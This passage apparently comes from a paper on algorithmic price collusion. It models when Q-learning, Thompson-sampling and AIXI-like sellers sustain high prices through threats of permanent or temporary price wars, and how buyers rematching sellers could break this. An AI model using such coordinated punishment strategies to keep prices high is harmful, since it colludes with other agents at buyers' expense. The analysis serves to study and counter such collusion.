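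The experiments are weak evidence about which outcome is more likely. Q-learning sellers can miss a plan that would raise their profits by 17.5 per cent. A Thompson sampler that meets the conditions of section 3 can't keep missing such a gain, because its policy comes close to a best response. Two such samplers should therefore not sustain high prices that depend only on stalled learning.

A Bayesian agent might never test a price cut, even if it knows the rules of the game. Suppose it charges 1.925 and believes that undercutting will, with probability h, start a permanent price war, and will otherwise go unanswered. At a discount factor of 0.95, it keeps its price high if

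412 − 0.95 × 189h < 337

This holds if h is a little over 40 per cent. Two agents with this belief would never test it, just as the defectors in section 2 never try cooperating.

Thompson samplers would sometimes deviate to test the threat of punishment, so permanent punishments would be risky for the colluders. Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment among their sellers, and explain that random exploration would sooner or later have triggered it. Agents that keep exploring would probably need punishments that end, so that one experiment doesn't destroy their collusion.

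The result without threats depends on one seller, the optimizer, keeping to a fixed rule. AIXI could play the learner, since that rule is computable and AIXI would learn to respond to it. It is unclear whether either of two universal learners would act as the optimizer, because neither can commit itself to a rule.

A third party who can change the game can influence which outcomes are stable. Suppose the buyers could randomly give each seller a new partner who knows nothing about its past, and that every new pair starts at the high price. A seller that undercuts is then punished only until it changes partners. With permanent punishment and a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting becomes profitable only if sellers change partners in nearly three rounds out of five. A single change of partner disrupted the trained Q-learning sellers, whereas patient agents who all expected the same high price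 could withstand frequent changes.
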